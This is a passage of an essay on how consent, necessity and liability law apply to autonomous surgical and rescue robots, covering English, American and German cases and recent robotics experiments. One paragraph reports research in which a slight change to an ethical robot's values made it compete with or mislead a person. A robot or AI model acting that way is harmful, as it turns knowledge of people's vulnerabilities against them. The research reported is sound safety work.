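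The Supreme Court has since narrowed the group of people who need these safeguards. The test in *Cheshire West* (2014) was whether someone who lacked capacity was under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. In *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), seven judges unanimously overruled it. Courts must now weigh the type, duration and effects of the restrictions, among other factors. The judges also held that someone without legal capacity may give "valid consent" to confinement if they have a basic awareness of how they live and can show whether they are happy with it, but that consent should not be inferred if there is serious doubt.

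Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty and valid consent* (2026) reported that three charities that took part in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". Wells (2026), in *The Discipline of Reasons*, thinks the court arguably permitted a breach of Magna Carta's guarantee against detention without law. The government's guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), warns staff that a person who complies has not necessarily consented, and that pushing carers away may be an objection. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deprivation of liberty in hospital after AGNI* (2026), the first detailed ruling on what the judgment means for medical treatment came only in November.

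This kind of consent applies only to confinement. A man with severe dementia who is plainly content in his care home may have consented to living there, but a surgeon cannot treat his contentment as consent to an operation. A machine that recorded his contentment as consent to both would be wrong about the operation.

### The lesser evil

The operation in *Re F* was for the woman's own benefit. Necessity in a different sense allows someone to injure one person for the sake of another when the alternative is worse. The Court of Appeal considered this in *Re A* (2000), a case about conjoined twins whom the court called Jodie and Mary. Jodie's heart and lungs kept both of them alive. Without an operation, both would probably die within months. Separating them would let Jodie live but kill Mary within minutes. Their parents refused consent on religious grounds.

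The court allowed the operation, and Mary died. Two of the three judges accepted that it was not in her best interests, so *Re F* could not justify it. One of them, Lord Justice Brooke, justified it as the lesser evil. English courts had refused to accept necessity as a defence to murder since an 1884 case in which shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a cabin boy. Lord Justice Brooke distinguished that case because the sailors had chosen their victim, whereas the twins' condition had already determined which of them could not survive. Lord Justice Ward instead compared the operation to defending Jodie from a sister who was killing her through no fault of her own.

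The table compares his test with two statutory versions and with presumed consent, on which German doctors rely when they cannot ask the patient.

| Test | Conditions, all of which must hold |
|---|---|
| Lord Justice Brooke in *Re A* | (1) The act is needed to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil. (2) It goes no further than is reasonably necessary. (3) The evil it causes is not disproportionate to the evil it avoids. |
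| Model Penal Code, section 3.02 | (1) The actor believes the act is necessary to avoid a harm. (2) That harm is greater than the one the offence exists to prevent. (3) No more specific rule covers the situation. (4) The legislature has not plainly ruled the defence out. |
| German Criminal Code, section 34 | (1) There is a present danger to life, body, liberty, property or another legal interest. (2) Nothing else can avert it. (3) The interest protected substantially outweighs the one harmed. (4) The act is an appropriate means. |
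| Presumed consent in German law | (1) The treatment cannot wait. (2) Nobody can obtain the patient's consent in time. (3) The treatment matches what this patient would presumably have wanted. |

The Model Penal Code's lesser-evil test requires only that the harm avoided be greater than the harm caused, while section 34 of the German Criminal Code requires it to be much greater. Most German lawyers also hold that one life can never outweigh another, so section 34 would probably not have justified killing Mary. A programmer who wanted to give a robot a necessity defence would first have to choose one of these tests.

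Presumed consent is closer to *Re F*, but it starts from the patient's will, whereas Lord Goff started from a reasonable person's view of the patient's interests. If a patient's family tells a German surgeon that she would rather die than lose a leg, that bears directly on whether he may amputate. Under the English Act, it is evidence about her best interests. The two approaches usually lead to the same result when nobody knows anything about the patient, because a doctor can only presume that she wants what most people want.

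### Why a refusal comes first

The law does not allow doctors to force a blood transfusion on a competent adult who refuses it, even though a lesser-evil calculation would, since a needle in the arm is a smaller harm than death. In 2002 a woman known as Ms B, paralysed from the neck down, asked her hospital to switch off the ventilator that kept her alive. Her doctors were unwilling, but the High Court found that she had capacity and that the hospital had been treating her unlawfully, and awarded her £100. She died after another hospital switched off the ventilator.

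A refusal can also bind doctors when the patient is unconscious. In the Ontario case *Malette v Shulman* (1990), a woman arrived at hospital unconscious after a car crash. She had a signed card in her purse saying that she was a Jehovah's Witness and wanted no blood under any circumstances. The doctor gave her a transfusion, which may well have saved her life. She sued him for battery and won 20,000 dollars. He had argued that he could not be sure the card still reflected her wishes, but the court found no good reason to doubt that it did.

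*Re F* lets others decide because the patient cannot, but these patients had already decided. Their cases have no counterpart to the conflict between Jodie and Mary or to Lord Justice Brooke's solution to it. The same person would suffer the injury and receive the benefit, so she can weigh one against the other herself. Most German writers therefore do not use section 34 to override a competent patient's decision about her own body.

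Doctors should check that a patient who refuses life-saving treatment understands and means the refusal, because death is final and she might have changed her mind. These are also the usual reasons given for overriding a refusal, but if they were sufficient, a competent patient could refuse only what did not matter much. When doctors check, they may conclude that a patient lacks capacity just because they think her choice is foolish, an inference the Mental Capacity Act forbids. The right to refuse has an exception for mental disorder, since the Mental Health Act 1983 allows doctors to give detained patients some treatments that they refuse.

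For other treatment in England, the order of priority is roughly this:

1. If the person has capacity and doctors can ask them, their answer decides. Consent makes proper treatment lawful, and refusal makes it unlawful even if they will die.
2. If they cannot answer, a valid advance refusal that covers the treatment decides.
3. Without such a refusal, an attorney or deputy with authority over the matter decides, in the person's best interests.
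4. If there is none, those treating the person act in the person's best interests, taking account of whatever they can find out about the person's wishes.

In an emergency, doctors will often reach the last step within seconds. They need not delay saving a life to search for a refusal that nobody has mentioned, and under section 26 of the Mental Capacity Act they are not liable for treating someone unless they are satisfied that a valid and applicable advance refusal exists. A surgical robot should not start a routine operation without evidence of consent, but a rescue robot should generally help unless it has evidence of a refusal. The rescue robot's designers have to decide much of how it will respond before they know who the casualty will be.

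### Paying for a justified injury

The trapped passenger whose leg the surgeon amputated has no claim against the surgeon if the surgeon took proper care. But a person who is justifiably harmed to benefit someone else may have a claim.

In November 1905 a steamship was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a violent storm made it too dangerous to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing the ropes as they wore through, and waves repeatedly threw it against the dock. In *Vincent v Lake Erie Transportation Co* (1910), the Supreme Court of Minnesota held that the crew had done what any prudent sailors would do. But it made the shipowner pay the dock owner 500 dollars, because the crew had deliberately protected the ship by holding it where it damaged the dock. Two judges dissented, arguing that the dock owner should bear the loss if nobody was at fault, and that people who do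 business with ships accept the risk of storms.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg described a similar case in 1978. A hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a locked, empty cabin and survives for three days by eating the owner's food and burning the furniture. Feinberg thought the hiker was clearly justified but also clearly owed the owner compensation. He explained this by arguing that the owner still had a right, even though the hiker was justified in infringing it. Judith Jarvis Thomson similarly distinguished infringing a right, which can be permissible, from violating it, which is wrong.

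Other philosophers, including John Oberdiek, reject this explanation. They think the owner's right never covered such emergencies, so the hiker infringed nothing. He may still have to pay for another reason, such as fairness, because he benefited and the owner should not have to bear the cost. This reason works less well when the person who acts is not the one who benefits. Suppose a rescue robot knocks a bystander over and breaks her arm because that is the only way to reach a drowning child. The child's family should pay if the debt comes from the benefit, but whoever used the robot should pay if it comes from the bystander's right. In the second case, a fire service that expects the bill may hesitate to send a robot. Historically, owners often received nothing when officials destroyed their houses to stop a city fire.

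The case for compensating an injured person who gained nothing seems stronger to me than the case against it. But the dock and the cabin were only property, and courts are much slower to accept that private necessity justifies breaking a stranger's arm.

 A duty to pay the bystander would, like the explanation owed after defective consent, arise without any violation.

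## Surgical robots: what the patient agrees to and what the machine decides

When a surgeon operates through a robot, consent works much as it does in any other operation, because the surgeon still chooses every cut. Nearly all robotic surgery in hospitals is of this kind. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million operations with da Vinci robots in 2025, according to the manufacturer, and in each the surgeon controls the camera and instruments from a console (Nordqvist, 2026, *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*). Research systems now choose some cuts themselves, and it is less clear that a patient who agrees to an operation has agreed to let a machine make those choices.

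### Autonomy in late 2026

A few machines already cut or destroy human tissue without a hand guiding them. *Surgery 4.0* lists lasers that reshape the cornea, robots that mill bone for implants, and radiosurgery systems that deliver a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain. It puts the first two at level 4 on the six-level autonomy scale, which seems too high, because a level 4 machine makes medical decisions and these carry out a plan that the surgeon has approved and can describe to the patient beforehand. Machines that draw blood decide a little more. One that the Dutch company Vitestro has tested on patients finds a vein with ultrasound, picks the spot and inserts the needle.

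Soft tissue is harder because it stretches, moves and bleeds. Nordqvist cites a May 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Urology* that found advanced autonomous work only on excised organs and in animals.

The best-known example is the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer from Johns Hopkins University. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how it performed part of a gallbladder removal on organs taken from pigs. One model uses the camera images to produce an instruction in ordinary words, either the next task or a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". A second model turns the instruction into movements. The researchers trained the system on about 18,000 demonstrations from more than 30 gallbladders. In some demonstrations, they deliberately started the robot in a bad position and showed it how to recover.

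The robot then did the clipping and cutting on eight gallbladders that were not used in its training, and succeeded every time without human intervention. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that the procedure has 17 tasks and that the robot was slower than a surgeon. Eight successes are limited evidence of reliability, because a system that failed on three gallbladders in ten would still get eight successes in a row about once in seventeen sets of eight. Videos on the project page for *SRT-H* (2025) show the robot missing a grasp, overshooting with the clip applier, and aiming a clip at two tubes when it should have closed only one. Each time, the first model issued a correction and the robot recovered, without a surgeon judging either the mistake or the correction.

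Engineers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) had a robot hold back tissue, pick up gauze and clip blood vessels in a living animal. For *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) in Seoul trained a program on 849 recordings of appendix removal in four live rabbits, then let it operate on four others with an instrument that cuts by electric current. It completed three of the operations in 15 to 34 seconds each. In the fourth, a safety limit stopped one arm before the program had done anything, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

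The surgeon in Seoul pressed a key to indicate the phase of the operation, because the phase-recognition software matched the surgeon's judgement only 24.6% of the time. The program therefore selected where to cut, while the surgeon controlled the timing. Current could flow only if five conditions held, including that the cutting instrument's jaws were closed and that the operator controlled the release.

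The humanoid robots that removed the gallbladders of two live pigs in San Diego, reported in *Nature* in July 2026, were much less autonomous than they looked. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) describes a senior surgeon steering the operating robot from a console. The team clipped the duct and artery with conventional instruments because no clip applier fitted the robot. The surgeon spent 56 minutes at the controls in the first operation and 32 in the second. The second operation caused some bleeding from the liver and spilled a little bile.

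According to the *Nature* paper on the teleoperated humanoids, a person did most of the assisting in both operations, and a second humanoid helped only briefly in one. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* describes that operation as the work of two humanoids side by side. In bench tests, the humanoid's instrument strayed by about 10 millimetres from a circle 80 millimetres wide, while hospital robots are accurate to about 1 millimetre. The university nevertheless reports a surgeon's view that the humanoid is just as precise as a purpose-built surgical robot. A patient who agreed to such an operation would be agreeing to let the surgeon cut with an unusual and rather clumsy instrument.

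### One gallbladder operation

Suppose an English patient agrees to keyhole removal of her gallbladder, and a future version of the Johns Hopkins robot will do the clipping and cutting while a surgeon supervises. She decides whether to have the operation and can limit what she agrees to. If she says that only a surgeon may cut her, she has not consented to the robot's incisions, however good they are.

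When a patient has her gallbladder removed, the surgeon decides where the clips go. The surgeon has to identify the duct and the artery that lead to the gallbladder, check that nothing else does, and cut between the clips. The law leaves this to professional judgement, and courts can assess afterwards whether it was up to standard. The patient's consent covers any reasonable route the surgeon picks. It seems to cover a route that software picks and the surgeon checks as well, provided nobody has misled her about who does the work. Surgeons most fear mistaking the main bile duct for the smaller one and cutting it. The patient has not agreed to that, but lawyers would normally treat it as negligence within an operation she did agree to, not as battery.

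If the camera shows an unexpected extra duct, working around it stays within the patient's consent because it changes how the agreed operation is done. Treating an unexpected ovarian cyst is a different operation. In *Kennedy v Parrott* (1956), the Supreme Court of North Carolina sided with a surgeon who found ovarian cysts while removing an appendix and punctured them. The court read consent to an internal operation as permission to do what good surgery required in the area of the incision.

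Canadian courts have been stricter. In *Marshall v Curry* (1933), a surgeon lawfully removed a diseased testicle during a hernia operation because leaving it would have endangered the patient. In *Murray v McMurchy* (1949), another surgeon found fibroids during a caesarean and tied the woman's tubes to spare her a risky pregnancy later. That was battery because she could have decided for herself after waking. Lord Goff mentioned both cases in *Re F* but declined to say what the English rule was. The model consent form for English hospitals is close to the Canadian position, since it limits extra procedures to those needed to save the patient's life or prevent serious harm to her health.

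To apply that wording to the cyst, a robot would have to judge how serious the harm would be and how long treatment could wait. If the patient sued, the court would ask which doctor had made that judgement and on what grounds. The robot should therefore report the cyst and leave it alone.

Bleeding raises fewer legal problems. Controlling bleeding caused by the operation is part of the operation, so it needs no fresh consent, and if the patient's life were in danger, necessity would apply anyway. She could lose blood while the robot waits for approval, so there is good reason to authorise it in advance to press on a vessel or seal it. The surgeon is responsible for that authorisation and its limits, because a clip placed blindly in a pool of blood can close the bile duct. If the patient has refused transfusions, her refusal still binds the whole surgical team during a bleed.

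Finally, the team may have to abandon keyhole surgery and open the abdomen. Surgeons normally warn patients about this, so a patient's consent covers the larger wound if it is needed. Before it started, the San Diego team wrote down three grounds for converting to open surgery: an unstable animal, too poor a view or too little room to continue safely, and a technical failure of the robot. A machine could monitor blood pressure and its own faults, but deciding that the view is too poor to continue takes judgement, and the patient accepted the possibility of a larger wound on the understanding that her surgeon would make that decision.

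Patients seem to make a similar distinction. For *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* (2026), Wu, Varnado and colleagues interviewed 50 people in Tennessee who had recently had surgery. Of these, 43% were highly willing to have an operation in which the robot controlled the instruments, but only 14% were if it also controlled decisions that could leave them disabled. The sample was small, and most people the researchers contacted did not take part.

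### Telling the patient that software will choose the cut

Many patients misjudge how much a robot does. In *Patient perception of robotic-assisted spine surgery*, more than two thirds of respondents believed a robot could perform most or all of the surgery, although some may have taken "perform" to mean physical help. Three of the 15 who had had robotic surgery were unsure whether the surgeon had used a robot. In the Tennessee interviews, 98% of interviewees wanted to know how the robot would be used and 74% its level of autonomy. Some compared this to being told that a trainee would take part.

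Patients may want to know more about the AI used in their care than the law requires doctors to tell them. Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether US law requires a doctor who recommends a drug partly because of a prediction tool to mention the tool. The legal scholar Sara Gerke thinks current doctrine does not necessarily require disclosure in most cases, with exceptions for patients who ask and for AI whose role is material to a decision about surgery (Medical Economics, 2025). *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) also starts from what a reasonable patient would find material. Doctors don't usually discuss automatic readings of heart traces with patients, but there is evidence that many patients see AI differently from such readings.

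The case against a duty to disclose the robot's role is that surgeons do not describe every instrument, and patients need to know about risk. If the robot cuts as safely as the surgeon, there may be no extra risk to mention, and under *Montgomery*, doctors should not bury patients in technical detail. But *Montgomery* also requires doctors to mention reasonable alternatives, and an obvious one is for the surgeon to do the cutting. Its test of materiality also covers what matters to the particular patient, who may care a great deal about who makes the cut. The argument for disclosure is stronger when the software chooses the incision than when it only suggests a drug for the doctor to consider.

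*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the American surgeons' society SAGES (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), recommends that surgeons tell patients what the AI does, how the surgeon can override it, what the alternatives are, and how much experience the surgeon has with it. It also suggests certifying surgeons for each AI tool. A surgeon who hid the lack of a certificate might then breach the duty to inform, even if the operation was competent. Certification would give courts something definite to check, though it would be little evidence that the patient understood the explanation.

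### Battery or negligence

If the surgeon doesn't tell the patient that a robot will do the cutting, her claim depends on whether she agreed to an operation or to an operation by a particular person. The model English consent form says that the hospital cannot guarantee who will operate. English law requires only a broad understanding of the procedure for consent to be real, so failing to mention the software would probably lead to a claim in negligence. But the form also says that the person operating will have appropriate experience, so a patient could argue that she agreed to be cut only by a person.

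In 1998 the English Court of Appeal quashed the assault convictions of a dentist who had gone on treating patients while suspended. Her patients had been wrong about her qualifications but not about the nature of the treatment or who was giving it, so their consent was valid. The case could be used to argue either way when a surgeon hands over to software, because the patient might be mistaken about who is operating or only about how. No English court seems to have decided this question.

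American law gives the patient a better chance of suing for battery. In *Perna v Pirozzi* (1983), the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that a surgeon commits battery by operating on a patient who had agreed to a different surgeon, even if he means well. Cohen raises the possibility of a similar claim when an AI-controlled robot replaces the expected doctor. The comparison is strongest if the robot operates while the surgeon does something else, and very weak if the surgeon approves each cut before the robot makes it.

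The patient can sue for battery even if the operation went perfectly, although she may not recover much in damages. To win a negligence claim, she has to show that she was injured and that she would have refused or postponed the operation if she had been told about the software. Many patients would have gone ahead anyway, so a surgeon who doesn't mention the software may often owe nothing.

### Who answers for the wrong incision

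Suppose the robot punctures the ovarian cyst without asking anyone. It has no legal personality, so the patient cannot sue it. If the surgeon had set it to treat whatever it found, he intended it to cut beyond her consent, and a battery claim against him looks plausible. If the software did not follow his instructions, he had no such intention, and she would have to rely on negligence or product liability.

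Hashimoto and colleagues divide possible liability among three parties. The surgeon may be negligent for following a recommendation that a reasonable surgeon would have recognized as wrong. The hospital may be liable for buying an unsuitable system or failing to monitor it, and the developer for a defective design or a missing warning. *Medical liability in paediatric robotic surgery* adds the bedside assistant and the nurses, who help set up and watch the machine. *Trusting Robots* points out that in Switzerland a surgeon's negligence can also be a crime. Counsel's *Robotics the future of surgery* notes that the robot's logs can show what the surgeon did and how the machine responded. This may make the right defendant easier to find than in ordinary surgery.

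Surgeons generally accept final responsibility, but this assumes they have time to intervene. In Seoul the program applied the current for three to five seconds in each of the three operations it completed. A surgeon who sees the instrument close on the wrong tissue has about that long to notice, decide and react. Blaming the supervising surgeon for not stopping such a cut would hold them responsible for a choice that somebody else's software made.

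Citeline's *More Robots In The Operating Room Could Mean More Lawsuits* quotes the law professor Frank Pasquale, who argues that where robots replace physicians entirely, "strict liability is more appropriate than standard negligence doctrine". The patient would then not have to prove that anyone was careless, which is very hard when a system learned its behaviour from thousands of recordings.

Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but the patient must show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. A robot that damages bile ducts less often than surgeons do might not count as defective, even when it does damage one. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, resolves doubt about whether software is a product by counting it as one.

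### What device regulation leaves to consent

Before a hospital can buy such a robot, the manufacturer must convince a regulator that it is safe enough. The main standard for this is ISO 14971, on risk management for medical devices. It counts any injury to people as harm but does not forbid harm. The manufacturer lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and reduces the risks, preferably by changing the design and only as a last resort by printing a warning. If a remaining risk is above the manufacturer's own limit and reducing it further is not practicable, the manufacturer may try to show that the medical benefit, which depends on the robot's ability to cut, outweighs the risk.

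IEC 80601-2-77, the standard for "robotically assisted surgical equipment", builds on IEC 60601-1, a general standard for electrical medical equipment. With a few exceptions, the general standard sets no specific requirements for hazards inherent in what a device is meant to do to the body. For a surgical robot, this leaves out the intended cut but still covers dangers such as unintended movement.

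ISO 14971 expressly excludes decisions to use a device in a particular clinical procedure. It requires the manufacturer to weigh harms and benefits across all the patients the device is intended for. A violinist is entitled to refuse a small risk of nerve damage in her hand that most people would accept, even if the manufacturer has found that the device's benefits outweigh its risks.

Regulation also makes it harder to say what the patient agreed to. Hashimoto and colleagues describe an American scheme under which a manufacturer submits a plan for future software changes and can then make them without applying again each time. The robot that operates in June may therefore run different software than it did when the surgeon described it in April. If the patient asked about the robot's record, somebody should tell her about any such change.

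Injury figures for surgical robots are of limited use because many incidents go unreported and a report does not prove that the robot was at fault. The most thorough count, by Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues, covers reports to the US Food and Drug Administration from 2000 to 2013 and includes 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Reported deaths and injuries stayed at roughly 83 per 100,000 operations. At that rate, the 3.15 million da Vinci operations of 2025 would have produced about 2,600 reports of death or injury, though both the robots and reporting habits have changed since 2013.

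These counts also leave out every incision that went as planned, so they would not include an operation that a robot performed perfectly on a patient who had refused it.

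## Rescue machines: force used before anyone can agree

A surgeon can usually ask for a patient's consent before a robot cuts, but nobody can ask a person whose heart has stopped. Ambulance crews have for years treated such people with mechanical chest compressors, which often break ribs. The common type uses a piston to push the breastbone down about five centimetres, roughly a hundred times a minute. Paramedics establish that the heart has stopped, fit the device and start it. The machine does not check for a heartbeat or an advance refusal, and it keeps going until someone stops it.

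### Broken ribs

Estimates of how often resuscitation breaks bones vary widely. *Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) complications encountered in forensic autopsy cases* cites published rates of 13 to 97% for ribs and 1 to 43% for the breastbone. Some of this spread comes from how doctors look for fractures. The review *Analgesic Use in Patients during Cardio-Pulmonary Resuscitation* reports that X-rays miss many injuries that CT scans show. Older patients also break more bones. *Rib fractures and other injuries after cardiopulmonary resuscitation for non-traumatic cardiac arrest* (Van Wijck, Prins and colleagues, 2024) pooled 74 studies and put the rate of rib fractures at about 55%. Injuries of any kind were about a third more common with machine compressions than with manual ones.

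David Smekal and colleagues compared mechanical and manual resuscitation in 2014, using autopsies of 222 people whom crews had failed to revive. They found broken ribs in 79% of those treated with a machine and 65% of those treated by hand. They found broken breastbones in 58% and 54%, figures too close to show a real difference. They attributed none of the deaths to these injuries. However, in *Computed Tomographic Findings of Injuries After Mechanical and Manual Resuscitation*, Canakci, Parpucu Bagceci and colleagues (2021) examined scans of 178 people whose hearts had restarted and, according to the review of pain relief, found no significant difference in complications.

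Doctors accept the fractures because a person without a heartbeat dies within minutes, and there is no gentler way to circulate blood on a pavement. This easily meets Lord Goff's conditions for treating someone who cannot be asked. It justifies chest compressions, but using a machine to give them needs separate justification. In a British trial with 4,471 patients, published in 2015, about 6% of those assigned to a machine were alive after 30 days, against 7% of those assigned to manual compressions. If the machine breaks more ribs and saves no more lives, a crew with enough people should probably do the compressions by hand. A machine is easier to justify in a moving ambulance, where a standing paramedic may be thrown about, or during a resuscitation long enough to tire the crew.

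Rib fractures from chest compressions hurt even when they are justified, and some patients regain awareness during compressions. None of the injury studies in the review reported whether patients received pain relief or sedation. The crew owes patients that care even though it did nothing wrong by breaking their ribs.

### Moving someone out of danger

People generally dislike a robot coming up behind them. Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions Are the Norm*, point out that people might welcome it if the robot were pushing them out of the way of a car, and ask whether the robot should presume their consent. No robot in ordinary use seems to make such rescues. The machines that do move people in danger are mostly vehicles, and most of the recent examples come from the war in Ukraine.

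Ukrainian ground robots carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, though this total includes supply runs and combat as well as evacuations. That autumn, a wounded soldier needed more than a litre of blood before he could be evacuated. Vivdych (2026) describes in *Blood by drone, then a monowheel and a robot* how his unit flew the blood to him by drone and a ground robot then carried him 14 kilometres to a safer area. *Ukraine’s ground robots just got much bigger* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that a newer, car-sized model can carry three casualties at once without a crew.

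In October 2026 Ukraine's 92nd Assault Brigade published footage of a heavy six-rotor drone lifting out a wounded soldier. This would be a world first, according to *Aerial Drones Appear To Be Picking Up Wounded Off The Battlefield* (Newdick, 2026). The brigade used the drone because the area was too heavily mined and watched for ground robots to be used, according to *This is a historic event* (Mukhina, 2026).

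People decided to send the machine in each of these cases. When one brigade sent a ground robot for civilians whose house a Russian drone had hit, its soldiers walked the entire route to shield them (Mukhina, 2026, *Its task is not cargo. Its task is people*). A casualty who is awake and climbs aboard has presumably agreed to the journey. If the casualty is unconscious, the unit has to judge whether the trip is safer than waiting. Sometimes it may not be, because Russian drones and artillery attack the evacuation vehicles, and one rescue took four robots (Murdoch, 2026, *Four ground robots for one evacuation*).

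Robots that lift casualties have made much less progress. In the 2000s the US Army helped fund BEAR, a prototype with two hydraulic arms meant to carry a wounded soldier, but no army appears to have adopted it. When a vehicle is used, comrades can do the lifting, and they can see that a leg is broken or hear a man scream. A lifting robot would have to detect these things itself and decide whether a possible spinal injury mattered more than an approaching fire.

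### The robot that could not choose

In the best-known experiment on robot rescue, Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu, working in Bristol in 2014, programmed a wheeled robot to keep a "human" from falling into a hole. The experiment involved no force, and the "human" was another robot of the same kind, an e-puck a few centimetres across.

Before moving, the rescuer used a simulation of itself and its surroundings, called a consequence engine, to predict what each available action would do to itself and to the human. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) sets out the rule for choosing. If the human would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot protected itself and pursued its own goal. Otherwise it chose the action with the least bad outcome for the human, even if that action risked a collision, which its rules normally forbade.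 In practice, it scored each action on how close it brought the robot to its goal and to the humans, and on whether it endangered the robot or a human, then took the action with the highest score.

When one robot standing in for a human headed for the hole, the rescue robot drove into its path. The "human" then steered clear using its own obstacle-avoidance program, although news reports described this as a push. When two "humans" headed for the hole, the rescuer sometimes saved one and occasionally both, but in 14 of 33 runs it saved neither. It repeated its calculation about twice a second, and nothing in its program held it to its previous choice, so it turned towards one "human", then the other, until it was too late to save either.

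Programmers can fix this dithering fairly easily, for instance by making the robot keep to its choice unless another becomes clearly better. Under German criminal law, a person who can save only one of two strangers with equal claims must likewise choose. They may save either, but they may not stand by while both die.

A later system, on humanoid Nao robots, tested a sample of possible actions because it could not try them all. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) recounts that, to verify the first system, researchers replaced its scores with logical rules. The rules compared how severe an outcome was and whether a human or a robot suffered it. The designers also found a danger in their own work. In Vanderelst and Winfield's *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), a person had to choose between two response buttons, and the robot waved its arms to stop her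 if she headed for the wrong one. A small change to what the robot valued made the same program compete with her or mislead her, because predicting how a person will come to harm is as useful for causing the harm as for preventing it.

### Necessity decided in advance

A passer-by who shoves a stranger out of the road has perhaps a second to think, so most people would forgive him if he misjudged the car's speed. The engineers who program a robot to do the same have months to think, and they don't know whom it will push.

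The philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio discussed this difference in 2017 in relation to driverless cars. The law treats necessity both as an excuse for people whose will gives way under pressure and as a justification. The excuse could never cover harm that somebody had calmly programmed in advance, but courts have applied the justification to people who deliberated at length, such as the surgeons who separated the conjoined twins in *Re A*. Santoni de Sio concluded that a vehicle might in principle be programmed to injure or even kill.

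Santoni de Sio then narrowed this permission a great deal. He rejected the rule that a machine should cause the smaller total harm, partly because lives may have no common measure and partly because people have a right not to be killed. A car may, and perhaps must, wreck a fence to avoid hitting someone, but it should not be designed to steer into people who would otherwise be in no danger. He also noted that the surgeons in *Re A* had a court's permission, and argued that a public authority, preferably an elected one, should set the rules for programmed harm.

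The criminal lawyer Ivó Coca-Vila objects more fundamentally to adding up harms. In his view, the law protects separate people, so ten lives do not outweigh one. The person threatened by a misfortune must normally bear it. Someone unconnected to the danger must accept minor interference to save another person, but not a life-changing injury. A rescue robot could therefore elbow a bystander aside to reach a drowning child, but could not cripple the bystander.

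One of Coca-Vila's examples shows how much a prior plan can matter. A car's brakes fail, and its passenger will survive only if it enters an emergency lane where two children are playing. He thinks the car may enter, because the lane exists for such cars and the children were exposed to that danger from the start. Many readers will find this hard to accept. His reasoning also suggests that a government could make people bear the risks of rescue robots just by publishing a plan, which is a reason to limit what such plans may contain.

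Wörner, in *Der Weichensteller 4.0*, compares the programmer to the switchman in a famous German problem, who diverts a runaway goods wagon from a crowded train and kills three workmen. German lawyers mostly say that the switchman acts unlawfully but may be excused because of his terrible situation. Wörner argues that a programmer who makes the same choice has no such excuse, because he is not in distress when he writes the software. On this view, the choice he programs must be lawful.

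Other German lawyers reply that the switchman picks out three particular men, whereas the programmer writes the rule before anyone knows who will be in which position. They argue that a rule that lowers everyone's risk treats nobody as a mere tool for saving others. Emergency call handlers already work under rules of this kind. They tell callers to start chest compressions on anyone who is unconscious and not breathing normally, knowing that some of these people will have a heartbeat. Lindsay White and colleagues followed up 247 such people in an American study published in 2010. About 12% had felt discomfort and 2% had a fracture, which is a small harm compared with the benefit of reaching the others in time.

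Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, doubts that cars will have the information these debates assume, and recommends that they brake by default and not swerve. A rescue robot has no equally safe default, because if it stands still, the car may hit the pedestrian.

### A push at a crossing

Suppose a robot at a pedestrian crossing can shove someone out of a car's path. This example uses invented figures to show how danger, injury and error interact. A bruise counts as 1 point of harm, a simple fracture as 30, a serious injury as 100 and a death as 1,000.

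If the car hits the person, it kills them in 20% of cases and seriously injures them in the rest, an average harm of 280 points. The push causes a bruise 90% of the time, a fracture 9% and a serious injury 1%, an average of 4.6 points. Let *p* be the probability that the car would hit the person if the robot did nothing. Doing nothing then causes an average of 280*p* points of harm. Pushing causes 4.6 + 28*p*, because one push in ten fails to get the person clear. Pushing does less harm whenever *p* is above 1.8%.

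Few people would want a robot to knock them down on a 2% chance of being hit. The threshold is that low because the comparison leaves out the option of shouting a warning first. Suppose half of all pedestrians jump clear when the robot shouts, whether or not the danger is real, but waiting for them to react cuts the success rate of a later push to 70%.

| Policy | Expected harm in points |
|---|---|
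| Do nothing | 280*p* |
| Push at once | 4.6 + 28*p* |
| Shout only | 140*p* |
| Shout, then push anyone who hasn't moved | 2.3 + 42*p* |

Shouting alone is now best when *p* is below about 2.3%. From there to about 16%, the robot should shout first and push only people who don't move. Above 16%, it should push at once. The gentler option has raised the threshold for an immediate push about ninefold. The legal requirement that force go no further than necessary has roughly the same effect.

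The robot also has to estimate *p* from its sensors, and real danger is rare. Suppose ten of every million crossings would end in a collision, and the robot detects nine of them. If it raises a false alarm at one safe crossing in a thousand, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms and nine correct ones. Pushing at every alarm would then cause about 5,200 points of harm, against 2,800 with no robot. If false alarms fall to one in ten thousand, the total drops to about 1,030. The robot now does far more good than harm, but it still knocks down 100 people who were in no danger, and about ten of them suffer a fracture or worse.

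Those people could complain, as Coca-Vila might, that they have been hurt for the benefit of others. The programmer can answer that, before anyone knew who would be pushed by mistake, the robot made every crossing safer for them too. This answer fails for anyone whom a push hurts much more than average. If a push does 40 points of harm to a frail pedestrian, the better robot raises the harm to frail people from 2,800 to about 4,900 points per million crossings. Unless it recognised frail people and pushed them less readily, it would leave them worse off than before.

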